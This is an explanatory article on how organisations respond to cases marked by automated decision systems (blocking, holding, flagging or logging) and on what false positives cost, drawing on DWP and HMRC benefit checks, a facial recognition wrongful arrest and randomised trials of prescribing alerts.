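# Human review of automated decisions: when to block, flag or log, and what false positives cost

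## How an automated decision reaches a reviewer

In human review of automated decisions, a person called the reviewer examines some of the decisions software has made and can change them. Benefits offices review claims this way, hospitals review prescriptions, and banks review payments. Companies that let AI agents operate computers review the commands the agents issue. Reviewing every case would lose most of the savings from automation, so software usually selects the cases too. It marks those that look wrong or risky, and the organisation decides in advance what happens to a marked case.

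A false positive is a case that the software marked as wrong or risky but that was fine, and a false negative is a wrong or risky case that it left unmarked.

### From claim data to payment

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has described in some detail how cases move through one such system. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment and repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying one. Now a machine learning model screens the requests, alongside other fraud controls.

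When someone asks for a Universal Credit advance, the benefit system sends their claim data to a model in real time, and the model returns a score, the probability that the request is fraudulent, according to the public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of fraud. For example, about 70% of requests scored 0.7 should turn out to be fraudulent. Not every model's scores are calibrated. Someone also has to set a threshold, the score at which a case moves from one response to another. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the model as passing claimants above the threshold to DWP staff.

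If the man's score is below the threshold and no other control picks him out, he typically gets his money the same day. If his score is above it, the request goes to a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines it. In this step, called deferral, the system sends the case to a person instead of deciding it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, gives a median delay of one day for requests that the model marked and an employee then approved. A man whose request is declined can ask again, and DWP decides his underlying benefit claim separately.

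DWP does not tell the employee the score, or even that the model sent the case. It also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk. An employee who knew that every case in the queue came from a fraud model might assume that something was wrong with each one, and including low-risk cases makes that assumption unsafe. The sample also lets DWP see fraud that the model misses.

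The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes the process in six steps, the last of which feeds the outcome of the review back to the algorithm as data. DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses payment, so the same decision settles the claimant's request and determines whether the model is counted as right.

DWP told a parliamentary committee by letter that its staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was less than 0.2% of advances a year.

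### Block, hold, flag and log

What DWP does with a high-scoring request is only one of four things that an organisation can do with a marked case.

- **Block:** the software stops the output or action, and it stays stopped unless someone reverses it.
- **Hold:** nothing takes effect until a reviewer has decided.
- **Flag:** the software marks the case for a person's attention while the case proceeds as normal.
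- **Log:** the software records the case for later analysis and alerts nobody.

Ordinary usage blurs the difference between a flag and a hold. The Guardian describes high scores as "flagged" for a human while payment waits, which is a hold. The BBC's *Universal Credit*, an article on the same tool, is more exact and says payments go "on hold" until staff have dealt with the referral.

Another of the department's tools is a true flag. Universal Credit claimants send their case managers about two million messages a month through an online journal, and a few of these suggest that somebody is at risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a simple statistical model that searches each message for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights and, if the result passes a threshold, turns the message red on the case manager's dashboard. The flag doesn't change where the message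 goes, and case managers can add or remove flags by hand. Staff eventually answer every message, so if the model misses an urgent one, the claimant still gets a reply but waits longer for it.

Both tools score a text or a claim and compare the score with a threshold. The department responds differently to each tool's result, and the score does not determine which response it chooses.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses another set of terms for human review, placing the human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). A hold puts the reviewer in the loop, but only for the marked cases. A flag puts the reviewer roughly on the loop, and a log puts a person over it. A block has no equivalent in these terms because no person is involved unless somebody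 complains.

### Two things a mark can be about

The advances model's output is a mark on a person's request. A false positive here is an honest request that the model scored as high risk.

In a different arrangement, one system produces an output and a second one checks it. A benefits agency might use one program to calculate each month's award and another to compare the result with earlier awards and mark it if it looks implausible. A false positive is then a correct calculation that the checker marked as wrong, whether or not the claimant is honest. Another example is an alarm that monitors an automatic controller in a chemical plant. Prescribing alerts are similar, but they check a doctor's order instead of a machine's output.

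People often confuse the false positives of an automated decision system with those of the checker that reviews it. Suppose an agency's fraud model flags an honest jobseeker, and a checker installed to catch the model's mistakes flags that result as doubtful. The fraud model has produced a false positive, which the checker has correctly caught. If two teams were asked for "the false positive rate", one could count this case as a false positive for the model and the other as a true positive for the checker, and both would be correct.

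The word "override", meaning a reviewer's decision to go against a system's output, is ambiguous in the same way. An employee who pays a request that the fraud model marked has overridden the model. An employee who dismisses the award checker's mark has overridden the checker but accepted the output of the program that calculated the award.

### The person as monitor

Each of these arrangements relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why that reliance is worrying. It describes industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks was to watch the automatic system and step in if it failed.

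Bainbridge argued against relying on an operator to monitor an automated system. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display, so an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But after a long period in which everything has run acceptably, the operator will not notice if the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see by what standard the operator is to accept or reject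 them.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to a benefits office. Claims don't change while a caseworker reads them, and the caseworker can ask for a bank statement that the model never had, so the task is not impossible in quite Bainbridge's sense. But the paper's question about the alarm applies fully, because a reviewer who sees only marked cases cannot notice that the marking has failed.

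Psychologists later used the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, divided the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, without checking or despite contrary evidence, as when a caseworker refuses an honest claimant because the tool marked the claim. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not prompt the reviewer, as when a false claim goes through because the tool did not mark it. False positives can lead to commission errors, and false negatives to omission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in a single experiment. Evidence of automation bias in work done with generative AI has also been accumulating, according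 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### An agency with 100,000 claims a month

How much work the reviewer gets, and what kind, depends mostly on the tool's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are in fact wrong or risky. An imaginary agency pays 100,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 are invalid, so its base rate is 1%. Its tool marks 80% of invalid claims and wrongly marks 5% of valid ones.

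| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of marked cases that are actually wrong or risky. Here it is 800 out of 5,750, or about 14%, so about six in seven marked claims are fine.

Many people find this surprising in a tool that catches four-fifths of the bad claims and errs on only one good claim in twenty. The reason is that the two percentages apply to groups of very different size. For every invalid claim there are 99 valid ones. The tool marks 0.8 of the one and 5% of the 99, which is 4.95, so false positives outnumber correct marks by about six to one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of bad cases that the tool marks and *f* the share of good cases that it wrongly marks, then

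precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the base rate rises to 10%, the same tool marks 8,000 invalid claims and 4,500 valid ones, for a precision of 64%. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, precision drops to about 3%. The base rate also makes overall accuracy a poor guide to such a tool. At a base rate of 1%, this tool classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claims correctly, whereas a tool that never marked anything would classify 99,000 correctly.

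The figures are invented but realistic. DWP reports that in 2024 its urgent-message model caught 79.7% of urgent messages with a precision of 15.3%, and says low precision is expected when the outcome is so rare. DWP's development data held about one urgent message for every hundred others. If live messages had the same proportion, the model wrongly flagged between 4% and 5% of the non-urgent ones. The labels are imperfect because staff had looked for urgent messages only among those containing particular key words.

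Other benefit checks have higher precision. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* is about a tool that selects Housing Benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two in three of the high-risk claims that staff reviewed were being paid the wrong amount, but the campaign group found that only one in three were over three years of real use. The tool may have got worse, or the pilot claims may have had a higher base rate; the two precision figures are not enough to tell which. DWP is also testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for a separate programme of reviews. Only 21% of reviews in that programme find a payment error, according to the research figure in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

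For the advances model, DWP instead reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among the requests the model marks as in a random sample. Precision can't be calculated from this ratio alone, because it also depends on how common fraud is. If the sample is representative of all requests and 1% of them are fraudulent, precision is 2.9%. The imaginary tool does considerably better, with precision nearly 14 times the base rate.

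The imaginary agency can respond to the marked claims in four ways. If it blocks them, it stops 800 invalid claims and 4,950 valid ones. If it flags them, it pays all 5,750 while a reviewer checks them. If it logs them, it pays all 5,750 and nobody reviews them until later. If it holds them, all 5,750 claimants wait for a reviewer to decide whether to pay.

Suppose the reviewer misjudges 10% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones. The agency then stops 720 invalid claims and releases 80, and it releases 4,455 valid claims and stops 495. Blocking would stop ten times as many valid claims. Even so, about 41% of the 1,215 claims that remain stopped are valid, because valid claims outnumber invalid ones in the review queue as well.

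The 10% figure also assumes that the tool's mark does not influence the reviewer. A reviewer who accepted 30% of the wrong marks would leave 1,485 valid claims stopped, about twice the number of invalid claims caught.

Even a good reviewer never sees the 200 invalid claims that the tool left unmarked. Only about one in 470 of the 94,250 unmarked claims is invalid, so a person told to check that group would be like Bainbridge's plant operator, watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

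The agency's records would show little of this. If the agency follows DWP and counts a mark as correct whenever the reviewer refuses payment, it will count 1,215 of the 5,750 marks as correct and report the tool's precision as 21% instead of 14%. If it then trains the tool on those outcomes, the training data will include 495 valid claims labelled as invalid.

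## What a false positive costs, and who pays

The 495 valid claims that the imaginary agency wrongly stops each month look like successes in its records. The harm depends on what happens to the claimants, which is easier to see in a real programme. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because it suspected from travel records that they had emigrated. About three in five turned out to be entitled to the money. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog.

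### How the match picked out people who still lived in the UK

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on it, and emigration is one of the most common reasons.

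To find these claimants, HMRC sent names, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with air travel records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, which in effect meant those with a flight out and no later flight back. But the UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of people arriving. The match relied mainly on the passenger details that airlines send before departure, which show only that somebody intended to fly.

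An honest claimant could fit that description without having taken the flight. One woman never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another missed a flight to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis, according to *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an article from the Belfast news site The Detail.

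Other claimants flew out but came home by a route that the airline data didn't cover, such as a ferry or the Channel Tunnel. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and returned through Dublin, crossing a land border that has no passport checks. The return route doesn't explain some cases. Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna and back to Heathrow for a five-day family holiday in 2023, and two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return.

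HMRC knew about many of these gaps. The Home Office had told HMRC that travel data could not establish where a person lived and was only a starting point for further enquiries.

### What the pilot had already shown

HMRC tested the match in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. After it removed a few cases, such as claimants who had died, 4,183 matches remained. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs of a continuing UK job, and dropped 527 people. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

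If everyone the PAYE check cleared was eligible, the match wrongly marked only about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample. Its precision was still 54%, because so few claimants had emigrated. The PAYE check raised precision to 61%, higher than in HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries (50%) and its earlier tax credit enquiries (around 40%). Even with that check, HMRC stopped the payments of 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

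HMRC at first believed that fewer were eligible. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a record of parliamentary business, shows that Parliament was told 933 of the 3,656 were eligible. The later count is about 50% higher. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. Those reversals would account for most of the difference.

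The errors were also much more common in Northern Ireland. The pilot marked 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. HMRC included Northern Ireland in the rollout anyway and opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, 744 of whom it found eligible.

HMRC made the process worse before expanding it in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it from the start of the process to the end. HMRC also began sending a 14-page form with 73 questions to every claimant who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which it believes was most of them. The Home Office data now covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed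 only after the rollout had begun. A longer period makes it more likely that a traveller's return journey is missing from the data, and it can lead HMRC to flag absences that ended before the child was born.

### Suspending payment before asking

HMRC suspended each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry. Its letter about the suspension gave claimants a month to prove that they lived in the UK, and if they did not reply, HMRC ended the claim. This was closer to a block than a hold, because the payment stayed stopped unless the claimant persuaded someone to restart it.

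HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, following guidance, made each decision to suspend. But with the PAYE check gone from the start of the process, those staff had little besides the match to go on, and lacked the information that would have shown many of the suspensions to be mistakes.

HMRC had reasons for suspending first. Suspending stopped the loss immediately, and the pilot suggested that most of the people affected would be ineligible. According to an internal document obtained by The Detail, a suspension also prompts people to get in touch. That is plausible, since few claimants in the pilot attended the telephone interviews HMRC invited them to.

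HMRC also expected the harm to be slight. In its equality assessment, it predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. Officials rated the risk as "remote" and believed appeals would deal with errors, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. An appeal can restore a payment, but only after the claimant has gone without the money and had to prove the mistake.

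### How many families lost payments wrongly

By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants (59%) as eligible and 9,010 (38%) as ineligible, with the rest unresolved. By late July the totals were about 14,400 and 9,300, with about 100 cases still open, according to HMRC's September 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. The rollout's precision was therefore about 39%.

Press reports have given very different numbers. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* refers to 23,000 families who wrongly lost their benefit, but 23,000 is the number of all families whose payments HMRC suspended, including those who had emigrated.

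The figure of 17,000 came from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, who told MPs that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 claimants by the end of December, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC later found that this count included cases it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's March letter to the committee. The corrected figure for the end of December is 12,800. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* gave an earlier count of at least 15,000, which probably also included unopened cases, since HMRC's corrected figure for the end of November is 10,800.

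The lowest figure, "over 8000", is in the National Audit Office's press release. It matches the 8,829 people HMRC confirmed as eligible but leaves out the 5,327 it cleared through late PAYE checks. HMRC had suspended those people's payments too, so about 14,400 is the better number.

Even the corrected figures were misleading while cases were still open.

| Position at | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
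|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| End of December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| End of January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

HMRC could clear an eligible claimant as soon as it had the evidence, but had to wait for a deadline to pass before ending the claim of somebody who never replied. The programme's precision, measured on its closed cases in December, would have been 8%, about a fifth of the eventual figure.

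The final figures are also somewhat uncertain. To clear the backlog, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some ineligible people may have kept their benefit. HMRC also ended the claims of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

These uncertainties make it hard to say why precision fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Moving the PAYE check meant that HMRC suspended more eligible people, but it does not explain the fall, because both percentages include the people whom PAYE checks cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations. The longer period of travel data may also have contributed.

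### Writing first

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and started again in March 2026 with a different process. It now writes to claimants first and keeps paying them for a month while they reply, so the mark on a claim is only a flag during that month. If claimants don't reply, HMRC suspends the payment and allows another month before deciding.

HMRC also changed how it selects cases. It again does the PAYE check at the start, and it leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

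If HMRC writes to claimants a month before suspending their payments, it pays ineligible people for an extra month. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. Paying that for one more month to all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the 2025 rollout would have cost about £1.8 million, some of which HMRC might have recovered. That is roughly 3% of the £60 million or so that HMRC says the rollout saved. For that amount, HMRC could have spared most of the 14,400 eligible families a suspension, provided that they answered the letter. The threat of a suspension a month later would have given them a reason to answer.

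The early results of the new process are encouraging but incomplete. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those closed ineligible. The final share of ineligible cases will be higher if eligible cases are again closing sooner. The improvement is weak evidence for the effect of writing first, because HMRC changed how it selected cases at the same time. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that it forecast, and it is considering using a longer period of travel data to make up some of the difference. In its letter, HMRC promises safeguards against the errors that a longer period caused before.

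### What follows from a mark

A precision of 39% is not unusual for a benefit check. HMRC's tax credit enquiries did about as well. The Housing Benefit tool that Big Brother Watch examined did slightly worse, at about one in three, down from 64% in its pilot.

But a mark from the Housing Benefit tool led to a review and did not automatically stop the payment. A household with a correct claim might have had to find documents and answer questions, but its rent money kept arriving in the meantime. The total harm from a system's false positives is their number multiplied by the average harm each one causes, and precision doesn't measure that average. The Housing Benefit tool wrongly marked about 200,000 people, many more than HMRC did, but most of them probably suffered much less.

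The arrest of Angela Lipps shows how much harm one false positive can do. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false identity to withdraw money from banks. Facial recognition software matched surveillance images of the woman to Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective compared the images with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media pictures and concluded that she was the suspect. US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail and lost her home before the case ended on Christmas Eve, after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

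A facial recognition search returns the people in a database who look most like the person in the image, whether or not that person is in the database, so a match is a reason to investigate somebody. The detective checked the match only by comparing faces again, and a woman who looks enough like the suspect to produce a match will often look like her to a detective too. The bank records were useful because they did not depend on her face. They existed before the arrest, as the PAYE records did before HMRC suspended anyone's benefit.

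### Who bears the cost

Most of the harm falls on the person the system wrongly marked. HMRC eventually paid eligible claimants all the Child Benefit it had withheld, but in the meantime a family with two children was about £45 a week short. HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible claimants' enquiries by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 families waiting into the new year. It could not tell the National Audit Office the average wait.

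Claimants also had to collect tickets, bank statements, school letters and medical summaries, which some found slow and intrusive. Pilbrow told The Detail that he was furious "at having to prove that I live in my own country". If an eligible claimant never managed to reply, the loss could be permanent.

Very little of this appears in complaints or compensation. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. It cited this low total and the low level of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience, but it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise in October 2025, even as calls from affected claimants rose to more than 3,000 a week. Families may not want to write to HMRC again once they have their money back.

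False positives take up reviewers' time. In the imaginary agency, a reviewer who gives each marked claim equal time spends 86% of the working day on claims that were fine. HMRC's staff also had to deal with people whose claims they had wrongly suspended, and handled over 22,500 calls between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for every suspended claim.

The organisation pays those reviewers and also pays to repair the damage. HMRC set up a dedicated telephone team, trained its new staff to do the PAYE check after all and ran the check on every open case. It commissioned an internal audit, then had to answer to the National Audit Office and two parliamentary committees. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). HMRC accepts that the episode reduced public trust, which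 could make honest claimants slower to answer its next letter.

Finally, false positives take staff time away from true cases. When HMRC stopped opening enquiries, it put off about 14,700 unstarted matches until the following year. If 38% of them were ineligible, as in the cases it had opened, HMRC kept paying about 5,600 ineligible claims because staff were busy undoing mistakes. A false positive can also do harm within a single case by blocking something useful, as in trials where hard-stop prescribing alerts delayed drugs that patients needed.

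### What a return of 14 to 1 includes

HMRC justified the programme partly by its return on investment, meaning the fraud and error prevented for each pound spent on preventing it. It estimated from the pilot that the return would be about 14 to 1. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually look for at least 3 to 1. HMRC expected to save £389 million over five years, including a little from other Child Benefit checks, at a cost of £28 million.

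The £28 million is HMRC's own spending. It excludes the hours claimants spend on forms and the harm of a missed payment. An organisation can therefore improve its return by passing work on to the people it investigates, for example by sending a claimant a 73-question form instead of having an experienced official do a PAYE check.

The reported return on reviews can even count false positives as savings. Suppose that the imaginary agency spends £15 on each review and saves £600 for each claim it stops. It reviews 5,750 claims for £86,250 and stops 1,215, so it reports savings of £729,000 and a return of about 8.5 to 1. But 495 of the stopped claims were valid. Without them, the savings are £432,000 and the return is 5 to 1. Those 495 claimants lost £297,000. If all 4,950 people whose valid claims the tool marked also spent three hours on paperwork, at £15 an hour, that would add about £223,000.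 Honest claimants would then lose about £520,000 in total, which is more than the agency saved on invalid claims and is left out of its reported return.

HMRC's programme is in a better position than this. Stopping an ineligible claim saves around £6,300, because HMRC might otherwise have kept paying it for years. HMRC expected to find about 75,000 such claims in five years. At the 2025 rollout's precision, it would also have investigated about 116,000 eligible people. The return would have fallen to 3 to 1 only if their costs had averaged nearly £900 each. Some families may have lost that much, but the average family probably did not. Including claimants' costs would have weakened the case for the programme without overturning it.

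HMRC's actual return is not yet known because it has not published what it spent on correcting its mistakes. It had assumed savings of £128 million in the first year and made about £60 million. HMRC attributes the shortfall to making fewer enquiries than it had assumed, but false positives account for roughly half of it. HMRC had predicted in its internal document that 64% of enquiries would involve an ineligible claimant. At that rate, the same 23,794 enquiries would have saved about £95 million.

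The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying new ways of finding fraud and error, with better control of the risks. HMRC had compared the programme with asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time. If each of the 6.9 million families spent ten minutes on this, the total would be 1.15 million hours, or 80 hours for every eligible claimant whose payments HMRC suspended in 2025. Few of those claimants can have spent that long proving where they lived. The comparison is a good argument for using travel records to decide whom to ask, but not for stopping payments before asking.

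## Choosing between blocking, holding, flagging and logging

An organisation that cannot make its automated system pick out cases more precisely can still change what it does with those cases. HMRC did this when it began writing to Child Benefit claimants before suspending their payments. Blocking, holding, flagging and logging differ in what happens to the case before any review, who has to act to change the outcome, and what happens if nobody acts.

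| Response | Meanwhile | Who must act to change the outcome | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The case goes no further | The person affected, by complaining or appealing | It stays stopped |
| Hold | The case waits | A reviewer, by deciding it | It goes on waiting, unless the hold expires |
| Flag | The case proceeds | A reviewer, by stepping in | It goes through |
| Log | The case proceeds | Nobody in time, though an analyst may correct it later | It goes through |

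The last column matters most when staff fall behind. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency holds all 5,750 claims that its tool marks each month but has only enough reviewers to decide 4,600. The other 1,150 claims wait, and about 990 of them are valid. After six months the backlog is 6,900 claims, more than the tool marks in a month. For these claimants, the hold has in effect become a block, except that they have no decision to appeal against. Flagged claims, by contrast, go through without review if no reviewer reads the flag, as if they had only been logged.

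The effect of a hold also depends on the proposed action. If the software proposes to make a payment, a hold leaves the claimant without the money during the review, but if it proposes to stop an existing payment, a hold keeps the money arriving.

### What decides between them

Blocking makes most sense where a mistake would do irreversible harm. Arthritis patients take the drug methotrexate once a week, while some cancer patients take it daily, and an arthritis patient who takes it daily by mistake can die. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices therefore asks hospitals to stop every order for daily oral methotrexate until someone has verified a suitable cancer diagnosis. The rule also produces few false positives, because a daily order for a patient without cancer is nearly always a mistake, and a doctor who is treating cancer can satisfy the check at once.

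Harm to a benefits agency is usually easier to repair. The agency can recover an overpayment from later awards, although money sent to a fraudster's bank account may disappear within hours.

A flag's usefulness depends on how quickly the harm happens. If an AI agent issues a command that deletes a database, the command finishes before a reviewer can read the flag, so the choice is between stopping the command before it runs and only recording it. An excessive monthly award causes harm more slowly, so a reviewer who reaches it after two weeks is too late to correct one payment but can still correct all the later ones.

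The organisation has to weigh this against the harm of delaying cases that were fine. In some settings that harm is very low. One hospital programme electronically blocked unnecessary tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes only 10–20% of diarrhoea among the hospital patients concerned. A sensitive test for it cannot distinguish an infection from harmless carriage. According to *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, unnecessary testing fell and staff reported no harm from delayed tests. The recorded infection rate also fell, though less testing may account for part of that fall.

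When a rule's precision is lower, blocking stops more valid claims for each invalid one. At the agency's precision of 14%, blocking every marked claim is worthwhile only if paying an invalid claim does more than six times as much harm as stopping a valid one. A hold can be worthwhile at a lower precision than a block because the reviewer releases most of the valid claims, though the claimants still have to wait. A flag can be worthwhile at a still lower precision because a false positive mainly wastes the reviewer's time. If nobody has measured a rule's precision, it is usually safest to start by logging its marks.

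Holds and flags also need a competent reviewer who is available in time. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and information that the software did not have. If nobody like that is on duty until Monday, a hold placed on Friday evening lasts all weekend. If the organisation has no such reviewer, it can only block or log.

These considerations can conflict, because letting a dangerous prescription through and delaying a necessary one may both do irreversible harm. Hospitals have run randomised trials on this problem, but benefits agencies rarely do.

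### Two trials of prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software can block the order, hold it or flag it. A block, known as a hard stop, prevents the order from going through. A hold, or soft stop, may last a few seconds and lets the doctor continue after acknowledging a warning. A flag, or passive alert, appears on the screen and requires no response. Unlike in a benefits office, the person who reviews the order is usually the one who wrote it.

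In August 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial of a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom considered the pair one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. If a doctor ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the doctor could get past the stop by entering one specific reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist.

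The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the nearly hard stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the usual-practice group (20 of 148).

The hospital's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the first group had gone for a time without a drug they needed, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. None came to harm as a result. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that denying it to the second group would be unethical. It agreed to the trial only if the researchers monitored patients for harm. Without that condition, the hospital might have seen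 a fourfold improvement and kept the alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records that the hospital abandoned the alert instead. It continued to rely on the pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year went on receiving both drugs, some of them for good reason.

The main result measures how often doctors obeyed the alert. A doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed still counted as a "desired response", just as a DWP employee who refuses an honest request makes the fraud model look right. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert, because a pharmacist who called later could not have affected the count. The result counts orders, not bleeds, so it doesn't show whether the benefit was worth four delayed treatments. Those delays happened even though doctors could telephone somebody.

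The same group, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, tested a milder alert on a different combination, warfarin with ibuprofen-type anti-inflammatory painkillers. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), they assigned 1,963 clinicians either to an alert they had to answer or to a commercial passive alert they could ignore. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the alerts that required an answer (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the alert that required an answer as with the passive one (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial found no evidence of a benefit, though the interval doesn't rule out a modest one.

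The two trials are weak evidence that a stop changes behaviour and a compulsory click does not, because they involved different drugs and compared the new alerts with different alternatives, a pharmacist's call in one and a passive alert in the other. Direct comparisons are better evidence, but *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) found only four. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, hard stops did better than soft stops in three of them, and none of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

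Some clinicians also found ways around hard stops. In one study that Powers and colleagues reviewed, users avoided a note template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy before continuing. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the stop. Entering a false value is worse than ignoring a warning, because the value stays in the record and other checks may rely on it.

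### From a silent alert to an interruption

Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Detroit, compared logging with interrupting by running the same alert both ways. The alert detected prescriptions for acute bacterial sinusitis that departed from the group's guideline, which recommends one of two antibiotics for five days. From April to August 2024, the software recorded these prescriptions without alerting anyone. In the same months of 2025, it interrupted the doctor and offered a prefilled, correct prescription. The share of patients who received the optimal treatment was 7% under logging and 30% once the alert interrupted (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*). Doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert.

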